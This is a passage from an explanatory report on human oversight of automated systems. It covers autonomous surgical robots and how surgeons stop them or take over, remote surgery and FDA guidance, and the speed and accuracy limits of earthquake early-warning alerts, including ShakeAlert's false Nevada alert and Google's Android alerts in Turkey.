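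Testing trained control software in thousands of physical trials would be slow and expensive. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain that someone has to calibrate the robot for each task and reset the scene by hand after each attempt, and that laboratories with one robot cannot run trials in parallel. They built a video model that generates what the camera would show after each movement, so that developers can measure how often the software succeeds without running it on the real robot. For suturing tasks on a practice pad, success rates in this simulation correlated strongly with those on the real robot. The results for gallbladders are preliminary, and the recordings behind that simulation contain successes and recoveries but no outright failures, so it may be worst at predicting failures, which matter most. Zbinden and colleagues regard tests on a real robot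 as essential before any system is used.

### Operations on live animals

Several groups have moved on to living tissue. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its system, trained in simulation, had autonomously held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. These are useful assisting tasks rather than an operation, but MedTech Spectrum called the test the first "clinical validation" of autonomous surgery, a term that normally implies patients. In January 2026, Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* reported an operation on a pig without human assistance. Even if everything happened as described, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

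Yee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital have published a much more detailed account. Their robot removed the appendix from live rabbits, making the cut with an electrically heated instrument. They believe theirs is the first learned system to use such an instrument in a living animal. To collect training data, they attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They then tested the robot on four others.

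The software completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits. In those three, the surgeon did not touch the instruments from the first approach to the final cut, a period of 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward position, and a safety limit stopped the arm before the software could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. With one failure in four trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%, at 95% confidence.

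These results understate the surgeon's role, because the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which of the operation's four phases it was in (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting). The team had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's input only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The robot could carry out the movements but could not reliably track the operation's progress. SRT-H's planner tracked progress well on dead tissue, but nobody has shown that it could do so in a living body.

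Two other findings give reason for caution about laboratory results. Practice on dead rabbits made little difference once the robot had enough recordings from live ones, and Yee and colleagues conclude that a system for living tissue has to learn from living tissue. If the same is true of gallbladders, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations may be of limited use in patients. The second finding is that a common way of choosing between versions of the software, measuring how closely each predicts the movements in recordings it has not seen, would have picked the most dangerous version in the Seoul team's tests if used alone. As the team retrained more of the network that processes the images, the predictions improved, but the share of simulated operations with a dangerous strain at the point where the instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%.

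### Remote control

Some striking robot operations involve no autonomy. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego used two humanoid robots to remove a gallbladder from a live animal. The robots, made by the Chinese company Unitree, cost less than $14,000 each, according to Newsgd's *Chinese humanoid robot used in landmark surgery*. People controlled both robots remotely, which puts them at level 1 on the autonomy scale, the same as a da Vinci. The experiment showed that cheap general-purpose robots may be able to hold surgical instruments, but it didn't test whether software can decide where to cut.

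Distance can also make a remotely controlled robot seem autonomous. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots* describes how an operator in Jacksonville, Florida, used a robot from the company Sentante to pull a blood clot out of a human cadaver in Dundee, Scotland. The operator still directed the robot's movements, whereas an autonomous robot may work with a surgeon standing beside it. Disconnecting the surgeon's controls would show the difference. A remotely controlled robot would have no instructions to follow, while SRT-H would go on to the next clip.

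### Robots for treating strokes

Remote control and autonomy can both help treat patients who live far from a specialist. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding autonomous robots for this reason. Its programme concentrates on thrombectomy, in which a doctor guides a thin instrument through the blood vessels to the brain and removes the clot that is causing a stroke. The agency's programme manager says that only about 12% of the patients who need the procedure receive it. Half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced centre, and the agency estimates that every ten-minute delay adds 39 days of disability.

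In August 2026, as Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reported, the agency awarded contracts to seven teams. It has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, and each team has to reach research milestones to keep its funding. Four teams are building robots that travel through blood vessels:

- Siemens Healthineers is combining commercial components with software that learns to navigate from X-ray images. MedTech Dive puts its award at up to $31.1 million.
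- Philips, with up to $33.7 million, is developing a steerable catheter that moves by fluid pressure and learns by imitation.
- Magnendo, with up to $32 million, will steer a wire through the vessels with a magnet outside the body.
- The University of California San Diego is working on a soft robot that reaches the brain by growing longer at the tip.

A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will build a simulation to test all four. The remaining two teams, at Stanford and Berkeley, are developing tiny robots that move through the body without a catheter.

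The programme aims to perform entire interventions without direct human input, which would be level 4 or 5. After two years, the teams must demonstrate some autonomous capability on a laboratory bench or in a biological model. Even after five years, in about 2031, they must demonstrate complete interventions only in realistic models, animals or human cadavers, not in patients.

The standard for a robot is also different in stroke care. A robot that removes gallbladders has to be about as safe as the surgeon who is already in the room. But a stroke patient several hours from the nearest specialist may otherwise be treated too late or not at all. A robot that fails more often than a specialist could still leave such a patient better off, provided that the local hospital could deal with a vessel the robot had torn.

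## Keeping a surgeon able to stop the robot and take over

In a well-equipped operating theatre, too, a surgeon supervising a robot has to deal with a torn vessel, despite spending most of the procedure on the loop. How much harm the surgeon can prevent depends on whether they gain control before the injury becomes serious, and on what the robot does in the meantime.

### One operation from plan to open surgery

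The table lists the steps of a hypothetical gallbladder removal in a living patient by a supervised robot similar to SRT-H, the system tested on pig organs. The times are estimates for a patient who is stable at the start. The last column gives a fallback a designer could choose for each step.

| Step | What the surgeon must see | Time available | What the robot does if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
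| Approving the plan | The scan, the order of the steps, any unusual anatomy | Minutes or longer | Does not start |
| Setting no-go zones | The boundaries on the live image, moving with the tissue | Minutes | Does not start |
| Confirming a clip or cut | The whole tube, both tips of the instrument, the clips already in place | Minutes | Keeps the jaws open and eases its pull on the tissue |
| Watching | The live image, the current instruction, the next irreversible step | The whole operation | Pauses when the surgeon releases a pedal |
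| Stopping | That something is wrong, even if the cause is unclear | A second or less, up to a few seconds | Stops by itself if it exceeds a limit on force or position |
| Taking over | The position, grip and power of each instrument | Seconds | Goes into the safest state for that instrument and alerts the team |
| Converting to open surgery | Why the operation cannot continue through small openings | Minutes | Nothing useful; people at the bedside must act |

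For the early steps, not starting is a good fallback because the surgeon can still do the operation by hand. Once the robot is holding, heating or cutting tissue, no single fallback suits every situation.

### Setting limits before the robot starts

The surgeon should approve the plan twice, once from the scan and again after exposing the two tubes. Only the second approval lets the surgeon account for what the dissection has revealed, such as an artery that crosses the duct. SRT-H's developers excluded that anatomy from their test.

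A no-go zone is a region that the software does not let the instruments enter. In a gallbladder removal, it would cover the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine and lies close to the smaller duct that the robot has to cut. The zone protects the patient even when an error develops too fast for anyone to react. In bone surgery it can stay where the surgeon drew it, but in soft tissue it has to follow the anatomy, and the software needs a margin for its own errors:

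margin = tracking error + tissue speed × delay + braking distance

No-go zones are hard to use near the tubes because the safety margin can be wider than the space available. As an invented example, suppose the software locates the main duct to within 2 mm, the tissue moves at 5 mm per second, the image reaches the controller 0.2 seconds late, and the instrument needs 1 mm to stop. The no-go zone must then extend 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 mm from the duct. If the first clip has to go 3 mm from the duct, the robot cannot place it. The designer then has to improve the tracking, slow the robot down, or leave that clip to the surgeon.

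A protected zone also works only if the software identifies the anatomy correctly. If it mistakes the main bile duct for the small one, it protects the wrong duct and guides the scissors to the main one. Smoke or blood can hide the duct, so the robot should pause when it can no longer track the structures it has to avoid.

### Confirming clips and cuts

If the patient is stable, the robot can hold its open jaws around the tube and wait for the surgeon to confirm before it clips or cuts. Suppose one cut in a hundred is wrong and does 10,000 units of harm, and the surgeon catches only 30% of these errors. Under the approval rule, confirmation then prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 30 units of harm per cut. If the surgeon also wrongly blocks 5% of correct cuts, at a loss of 20 units each, and the delay and the surgeon's time each add a loss of one unit, the total loss is about 3 units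 per cut. These figures are illustrative, but the benefit is about ten times the loss, so moderate errors in them would not change the result.

If the surgeon had to confirm each of SRT-H's six clips and two cuts, at ten seconds each, the operation would take 80 seconds longer. That delay matters less than the risk that the surgeon starts pressing the button out of habit. Four confirmations may be enough, one before the first clip on each of the two tubes and one before each cut. The first clip commits the robot to its identification of the tube, and a cut is irreversible.

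A prompt such as "Clip this tube?" shows the surgeon the software's answer first, which encourages automation bias. Instead, the surgeon could mark the tube on an unmarked image, and the robot would continue only if its own choice matched. This takes longer, and a hospital would have to measure whether it catches more errors. It also fails when a misleading view leads both the surgeon and the software to the same mistake. Another source of information would help, such as imaging with a dye that makes the bile ducts glow under infrared light.

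Sensors in the instrument can provide another check. The American surgeons' society SAGES (2025) mentions powered staplers that sense the compression of tissue. A clip applier with a similar sensor could stay open if the tissue between its jaws were much thicker than expected. The sensor would not identify which tube was in the jaws, but it might detect other tissue caught there.

### Watching and stopping

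To supervise the robot, the surgeon has to know what it is doing and what it will do next. SRT-H's planner produces its instructions in words, so a screen could show them beside the camera image. A surgeon who reads "clip the left tube" but sees the instrument move to the right has a reason to stop it. But the planner issues a new instruction every three seconds, which may leave too little warning before an irreversible step. A scheduled pause gives the surgeon more time than a faster display could.

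Designers might also want an alarm for when the planner flags its own movements as needing correction. It would be more useful to sound it after several corrections in a row, when the robot is probably failing to recover, than at every flag. The planner judges whether its movement needs correction 100 times in five minutes, and at the 95% accuracy it achieved in testing, about five of those judgements would be wrong. Many of the correct flags would concern harmless slips, so a surgeon who heard an alarm at every flag might soon ignore it.

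A simple fallback is a pedal that the surgeon must hold down for the robot to move. If the surgeon leaves or collapses, the robot pauses. Holding the pedal down doesn't prove that the surgeon is paying attention, since the surgeon can do so while looking elsewhere.

Stopping takes less time than taking over because the surgeon does not need to know what has gone wrong. Even so, a person cannot stop every movement in time. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice an error and release the pedal, and the robot then needs 1 mm to brake, the highest speed at which supervision works is

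speed = (distance to the structure − braking distance) ÷ time to stop

With the tip 5 mm from the duct, this gives (5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 mm per second. At 10 mm per second, the tip would reach the duct in half a second, before the surgeon had reacted. These times and distances are again illustrative, but a manufacturer can measure the real ones and slow the robot near delicate structures. Where this would make the operation too slow, no-go zones and force limits have to protect the patient instead.

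### Takeover as a sum of times

To take over, the surgeon has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene, reach the controls and make the first useful movement. The total is the takeover time:

T = notice + understand + decide + reach + act

The next table compares a surgeon watching with both hands near the controls to one doing other work in the same room. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a surgical or simulator study.

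| Part of the takeover | Surgeon watching at the controls | Surgeon doing other work in the room |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notice | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Understand | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Decide | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Reach the controls | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Make the first useful movement | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Total | 10 seconds | 35 seconds |

Suppose an artery starts to bleed at 200 ml a minute. The patient loses about 33 ml before the first surgeon acts and about 117 ml before the second. An adult has roughly five litres of blood, so neither loss is dangerous in itself. But if blood covers the camera's view after 20 seconds, only the first surgeon can see where to place the forceps. The chance of a simple repair is therefore lost long before the bleeding threatens the patient's life.

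Average takeover times can hide dangerously slow ones. A team that averages ten seconds may seem safe with a 20-second window, but if one takeover in ten lasts 25 seconds, at least one in ten comes too late. A hospital should therefore also measure the slowest takeovers, using faults the surgeon does not expect, and count the cases in which the surgeon never notices the fault.

Different parts of the takeover time need different remedies. An alarm for sudden bleeding can help the surgeon notice it sooner, and a display of the robot's last instruction may help the surgeon understand what action the robot was carrying out. The team can make part of the decision beforehand by agreeing that any unexpected bleeding leads to a takeover. Keeping the surgeon at the console shortens the time to reach the controls, but the surgeon then can't do other work while the robot operates, which removes one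 of the attractions of automation.

The last part, making a useful movement, depends on the surgeon's manual skill, which fades without practice, and on how the robot transfers control. The surgeon's hand controls may be pointing in a different direction from the instruments, so an instrument could jump if the robot connected them immediately. If the forceps copied the surgeon's open fingers, they would let go of the tissue. The robot should therefore keep its grip until the surgeon's fingers match it, and then follow the surgeon's hands. Control can also fail to pass from the surgeon to the robot, as it did in one of the Seoul team's rabbit operations.

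### When freezing is dangerous

Freezing protects the patient when the danger comes from the robot's next movement. It does not help if the danger comes from the instrument's present position or from an injury that has already happened. The fallback should depend on what the instrument is doing:

- If forceps are pressing on a bleeding vessel, they should keep pressing. Letting go would restart the bleeding.
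- A heated instrument should switch off its power and move slightly away from the tissue, since a hot tip can keep burning after the current stops.
- Forceps that are stretching tissue should ease their pull. Breathing moves the organs, so a rigid arm may pull harder and harder without moving at all.
- An open clip applier can wait around a tube. If it has already begun to close, opening it and closing it may both do damage, so the designer has to test which is safer.
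- A catheter in an artery of the brain may block the blood flow if it stays where it is and tear the vessel if it withdraws. A person who can treat the patient has to be close by.

In live animals, the Seoul team's software for recognising the phase of the operation was far too unreliable for the robot to use in choosing its fallback. A safer design uses quantities that the robot measures directly, such as force, jaw position and whether the power is on. It needs to recognise less of the operation, but it still cannot tell whether a closed pair of forceps is holding a bleeding vessel or healthy tissue. The surgeon could record which it is when closing the forceps, or the robot could hold its grip by default until someone at the bedside has looked.

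The stop function should also work when the main software has crashed. During a power failure, mechanical brakes can hold the arms and protect the patient from uncontrolled movement. The bedside team then needs a way to release the brakes by hand, because locked arms can obstruct a repair.

### Converting to open surgery

Sometimes the surgeon cannot fix a problem through the robot's instruments and has to open the patient's abdomen. The team removes the instruments, moves the robot's arms away and makes a larger cut. If this takes five minutes and an artery is bleeding at 200 ml a minute, the patient loses a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood. Someone at the bedside therefore has to slow the bleeding while the others prepare.

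A surgeon at a conventional console sits outside the sterile area, so they may also have to put on a sterile gown and gloves before touching the patient. Some designs avoid this delay, such as a type of robot in FDA's *Product Classification* that allows both the surgeon and the main controls to be inside the sterile field. This can help the surgeon reach the patient sooner, but only once they have noticed the bleeding.

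Converting to surgery without the robot takes people whom no software setting can replace. An FDA discussion paper on surgical robots (2015) describes the robot as part of a larger system that includes people, healthcare organisations and other medical products. A surgeon who can operate without the robot should be present before a supervised robot starts, and the bedside team should practise removing it. A hospital that automates so that it can manage without such a surgeon will have no one to finish the operation if the robot has to be stopped.

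### When the connection fails

In remote surgery, the person who controls the instruments can't walk over to the patient. On 25 October 2026, the surgeon Vipul Patel removed a patient's prostate from a console about 56 km away. El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026), an opinion column on Chilean law, describes this as the first documented robotic operation between two hospitals in the United States. The FDA had authorised it as part of a study of the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, but had not approved the robot for sale. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد* reports that a doctor and a surgical team stayed beside the patient for the 103-minute operation, ready to intervene. The operation succeeded, but that is little evidence of how the team would have coped with a lost connection.

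The 56 km distance added little more than half a millisecond to each round trip, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. Earlier research operations connected Florida with Luanda in Angola, roughly 11,000 km away, a round trip of at least 110 milliseconds through fibre. Cameras, video compression and network equipment add further delay. With a total delay of 200 milliseconds, an instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 4 mm before the surgeon sees the effect of a command.

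A deteriorating connection can be more dangerous than a complete break, which software can easily detect because signals stop arriving. The picture may freeze for a moment while the surgeon keeps moving, or old commands may arrive together after a gap. The robot should check the age of each command and discard those that are too old, and the console should show the surgeon when the image is out of date. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends recording the response time, lost data and brief interruptions throughout the operation, since the team may not notice them as they happen.

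The robot also needs a sequence of fallbacks for a lost connection. If the connection drops for a fraction of a second, the robot can hold its position and switch off any heated instrument. If the connection does not return within a few seconds, the robot can ease its pull on the tissue and alert the bedside team. Someone there then takes over the robot at a local console or continues the operation without it. The remote surgeon should not regain control automatically when the signal returns, because someone at the bedside may by then have a hand on the instruments.

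A second connection lowers the risk only as far as it is independent of the first. If each connection fails in one operation in 200, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same operation about once in 40,000 operations. But if both cables pass through the same hospital router, both connections can fail when that router breaks. The designer should therefore test the system by disconnecting the whole site, not just one cable.

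The need for a local team also limits where remote surgery can help. Asharq Al-Awsat cites a 2026 study that found no registered general surgeon in 1,180 American counties, home to 15.1 million people. These counties could benefit greatly from a distant specialist, but many may lack a surgeon who could take over. The study counted surgeons by address, so it does not show which hospitals could provide a backup. A hospital with a general surgeon but no specialist may be a better place for remote operations than one with neither.

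El Mostrador considers remote mentoring the more realistic step for Chile. A specialist watches on a screen and advises a local surgeon, who performs the operation. If the connection fails, the local surgeon loses the advice but already holds the instruments, so no one has to take over. However, the patient depends on the local surgeon's ability throughout. For operations performed remotely, the column calls for Chilean law to set a maximum delay and a procedure for a connection that deteriorates during a dissection. It also raises the question of whether surgeons should have to practise disconnections before they operate remotely.

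### What reports of failures can show

The commentary *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and Drukarch, 2021) cites an analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) of reports the FDA received from 2000 to 2013 about adverse events involving surgical robots. These were older robots that surgeons controlled directly, so the analysis cannot show how often a surgeon would have to take over from a robot that plans its own movements.

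AI-assisted surgical navigation, which Reuters investigated in 2026, shows the surgeon where an instrument is inside the patient's body. If the display is wrong, a surgeon who relies on it may move the instrument somewhere dangerous, even while in full control of it.

An injury report can show that a device was used in an operation in which a patient was hurt, but it seldom proves that the device caused the injury. Several reports may describe the same event, while other events go unreported. An increase in reports may also reflect wider use or more publicity. To estimate an injury rate, investigators need the number of operations. To determine whether the software caused injuries, they need to compare similar operations with and without it. Weak evidence of cause does not show that the device is safe, however, and several reports of the same unusual error are a good reason to inspect it.

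Adverse event reports are even less useful for studying takeovers. A surgeon who stops the robot just in time may have no injury to report, so successful takeovers are missing from the reports. Manufacturers could fill this gap by recording when each fault began, when the surgeon reacted and when the surgeon took control. Together with video of the operation, these records would also show whether the surgeon had enough time, which is often unclear from a narrative written afterwards.

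### What the FDA covers so far

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot. Its topics include delay, control of instrument position, the surgeon's view, wireless technology and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). All of these affect how quickly a surgeon can stop a robot or take over. According to Medmarc, an insurer of medical device companies, the draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner but excludes autonomous and remotely operated ones (*FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). The FDA considers a robot remotely operated if its console is anywhere outside the patient's operating room, even next door.

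The boundary is less clear for a robot like SRT-H, which acts autonomously but under a surgeon's supervision, so it seems to meet only one half of the definition. The draft excludes both interventional catheters and autonomous systems, which rules out at least the catheter-based designs among the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding on both grounds. Medmarc notes that the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to the excluded systems, but a manufacturer cannot infer from this what evidence would be sufficient.

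The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to discuss their experiences with such devices. Medmarc says the topics include terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy. The workshop can inform later rules but does not create any.

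Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance, and settle questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The cybersecurity request deserves scrutiny where a robot accepts commands over a network, because an attacker could delay or block the surgeon's stop signal. Simulation matters for testing takeovers because nobody can ethically cause a serious bleed in a patient to time the surgeon's response. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that finishing the guidance is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

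The FDA can already require relevant tests for individual devices. Its 2024 conditions for Virtual Incision's robot, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), include device-specific training and tests showing that people can use the controls safely in all the robot's intended settings. A manufacturer of a supervised robot could add unexpected faults and timed takeovers to such tests.

A separate FDA discussion paper from August 2026 uses two scales to grade the risk of medical devices with generative AI, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA treats an action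 under continuous clinical supervision differently from a fully autonomous one.

That distinction makes sense only if the supervisor can intervene in time. If a robot can cut the wrong duct in half a second, it is in practice autonomous during that half second, even with an attentive surgeon at the controls. It is much less independent if it waits for confirmation before closing the scissors. The FDA could therefore require manufacturers to measure how long surgeons need to take over, compare that with the time available to stop each dangerous action, and count supervision as a protection only where the surgeon is fast enough.

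The discussion paper also proposes assessing devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, first with tests outside the clinic and then with evidence from clinical conditions. One option Mondaq describes is shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Surgical planning software could propose clips and cuts during ordinary operations without showing them to the surgeon. Comparing the proposals with what the surgeon did would reveal some dangerous errors at no risk to the patient, but it could not show whether a surgeon would stop the robot in time.

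None of this is binding yet. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA took comments on the paper until 19 October 2026 and that an agency director said the aim is "formal policy guidance". Until such guidance exists, the manufacturer has to justify its choice of stops, takeovers and fallbacks for each device, and a hospital planning to use the robot should ask to see the measurements behind that choice.

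## Earthquake alerts that leave no time for approval

No supervisor is fast enough to check an earthquake alert before the software sends it. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, call real-time human oversight of these alerts "impossible". For most other hazards, such as floods, scientists and emergency managers have time to agree on a warning first. With earthquakes, people have to exercise their judgement before the earthquake or after the alert.

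### How an alert outruns the shaking

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P-waves travel at roughly 6 km per second and do little damage. S-waves shake the ground harder but travel at only about 3.5 km per second. A warning system uses the gap between them:

1. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves.
2. Software compares the readings from several sensors to estimate where the earthquake started and its magnitude, which measures its size at the source.
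3. From the magnitude and the distance, the software predicts the intensity of the shaking in each place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, 3 is weak, 5 moderate and 8 severe.
4. Phones receive an alert wherever the predicted intensity is above a threshold. Electronic signals travel far faster than S-waves, so the alert can arrive first.

*Uttarakhand State Earthquake Early Warning System*, a paper on a network in the Indian Himalaya, calculates the warning time by subtracting the time the system needs from the time the S-waves take to arrive. The network collects three seconds of data from at least four sensors before it makes any decision.

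At 3.5 km per second, the S-waves reach a town 100 km away in about 29 seconds. If detection and delivery take 10 seconds, people there have about 19 seconds to take cover. A 20-second human check would use up all of that time.

| Distance from the earthquake | S-waves arrive after | Warning without a check | Warning with a 20-second check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 km | 10 seconds | None | 20 seconds too late |
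| 50 km | 14 seconds | 4 seconds | 16 seconds too late |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 second too late |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 47 seconds | 27 seconds |

Every system has a blind zone around the earthquake where the alert comes too late. In this example, the check would extend the zone's radius from 35 km to 105 km, making its area nine times as large. Only people farther away would still be warned in time, and they usually need the warning least because shaking weakens with distance.

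Actual warning times can be even shorter. On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2024), ShakeAlert released its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with the right magnitude and a location about 5 km off. The S-waves needed about 18 seconds to reach Carson City, so the city had less than two seconds of warning, minus the time the message took to reach phones. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, Saunders and Wald (2025) found that many users reported receiving alerts later than ShakeAlert's release times would suggest, and concluded that delivery delays are substantial and vary widely.

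### The false alert of 4 December 2025

Almost a year later, ShakeAlert falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in the same part of Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) puts the first message at 8:07:09 a.m., about a minute later than the time in the cancellation notice. The software predicted that the S-waves would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds, Reno in 12 and South Lake Tahoe in 15.

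The warning went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alerts system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* reported that people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles from the supposed earthquake, received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on. The federal system covers only areas with a predicted intensity of 4 or more. The software predicted 3 for Sacramento, which is closer to the supposed earthquake than the Bay Area, so the Bay Area warnings probably came through the app or the operating systems.

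Communications problems caused three of the five false signals behind the alert. Two scientists comment on the source of these problems in Graff (2025), *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that a faulty power system at one station played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. USGS admitted that its safeguards against such signals were "insufficient".

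USGS cancelled the alert and deleted the web entry several minutes later, according to KION (2025). SFist (2025) reported that USGS apologised on social media at 8:45, almost 40 minutes after the alert. People in San Francisco could tell much sooner that something was wrong, because S-waves from Nevada would have reached them in less than a minute and a half and nobody had felt any. A cancellation within minutes can still stop a city from sending out inspectors or closing a bridge.

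Five members of Congress from California wrote to the director of USGS the following week (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking at once, what safeguards check unusual readings and whether USGS was considering more. They also asked how USGS was working with local emergency officials and what criteria determine whether the public gets an alert. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to the Trump administration's cuts at federal agencies. The Department of the Interior replied that the cause was "purely technical". The list of faults doesn't settle this dispute, because a power supply can fail whether or not an agency has enough technicians.

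Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the alert. USGS does not appear to have announced that it has finished the software changes it promised in January 2026. In March, its automatic detection system listed more earthquakes that had not happened, at several places in Northern California and offshore. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) gives their magnitudes as between 3.2 and 3.8. No phone alarms sounded, and the magnitudes were below ShakeAlert's 4.5 minimum for public alerts.

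### ShakeAlert's record

The false Nevada alert was an exception to ShakeAlert's fairly good record. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the 95 events that the software had rated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023, and found that all but one were real earthquakes. Lux described the Nevada alert as the first that ShakeAlert had sent by mistake, so the one false event in the study apparently led to no public warning.

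ShakeAlert counts an event as false if the earthquake catalogue lists nothing within 100 km and 30 seconds of it, so the label can include real earthquakes that the software put in the wrong place. Six of the seven events counted as false were of this kind. People near such an earthquake may get no warning, while others far away get one they don't need. The software also produced no estimate for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the edge of the network, where fewer sensors surround the source.

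These counts provide little evidence about very large earthquakes, which are rare but are when warnings matter most. They also measure detection, so an event can count as a success even if the alert reached people after the shaking.

### Google's phone network

Many countries lack a seismic network dense enough for early warning. Google uses Android phones instead, since nearly all of them contain an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. When a phone is plugged in and lying still, its software monitors the accelerometer for the sudden acceleration caused by a P-wave or S-wave. It then sends the reading and an approximate location to Google's servers, which search for an earthquake that would explain the readings from many phones.

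Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) reported in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that the phone-based system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. It delivered alerts for about 60 earthquakes a month, across 98 countries. In a user survey, 36% of respondents said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards.

The system sends two kinds of alert. "Be Aware", for weak or light shaking, is an ordinary notification, which Do Not Disturb silences. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm whatever the phone's settings. The estimated magnitude largely determines who gets which alert, so if the estimate is too low, people who needed the loud alarm can get the quieter notification and sleep through it.

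On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey at 4:17 in the morning. Google's software estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A 7.8 earthquake releases over 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that the system sent 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people could have received one, some with up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got the quieter alert. A second large earthquake that day triggered only 8,158 Take Action alerts. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes, but nobody can say how many a louder warning would have saved.

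The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists the three causes that Google gave for the failure. The software evaluated too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength, and too many phones supplied unreliable readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, and the software then had to separate those vibrations from the earthquake.

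Google changed the algorithm and reran the earthquake in simulation, and this time the system generated ten million Take Action alerts. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the right answer when they revised the algorithm, and it may still fail in another earthquake.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025 was a better test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's own researchers, found that the system detected it in 5.3 seconds. By then, 560 phones had responded within 30 km of the source, an area with only two seismic stations. The software's magnitude estimate rose to about 6.0, close to the true value. About 90% of people in the area with at least weak shaking lived where a timely Be Aware alert was available.

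The stronger alert still failed. The final estimate was slightly too low, so the Take Action zone lay mostly offshore. Of roughly eight million people exposed to moderate or stronger shaking, only about 117,000 were in places that got a Take Action alert, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. Most of the others had already received the quieter alert, which was useful because the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have woken few people at night.

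### Choosing the threshold

The most important human decision is how likely damage must be before the software sends an alert. Minson and colleagues calculated the consequences of this choice for an imaginary system that immediately has the correct magnitude and location of every earthquake. Even this system makes many errors, because the shaking at a given place is often half or twice what the magnitude and distance suggest.

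Their example is a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. They also give a formula for the share of preventable losses that the alerts save, which can be rearranged as

share saved = c × (1 − 1 ÷ (r × q))

Here c is the share of damaging earthquakes for which the user gets a correct alert, q is the share of alerts that are correct, and r is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting on an alert. The first three columns of the table give their results, and the last two apply the formula to them.

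| Alert if the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false | Losses saved if damage costs 100 times as much as acting | Losses saved if damage costs twice as much as acting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
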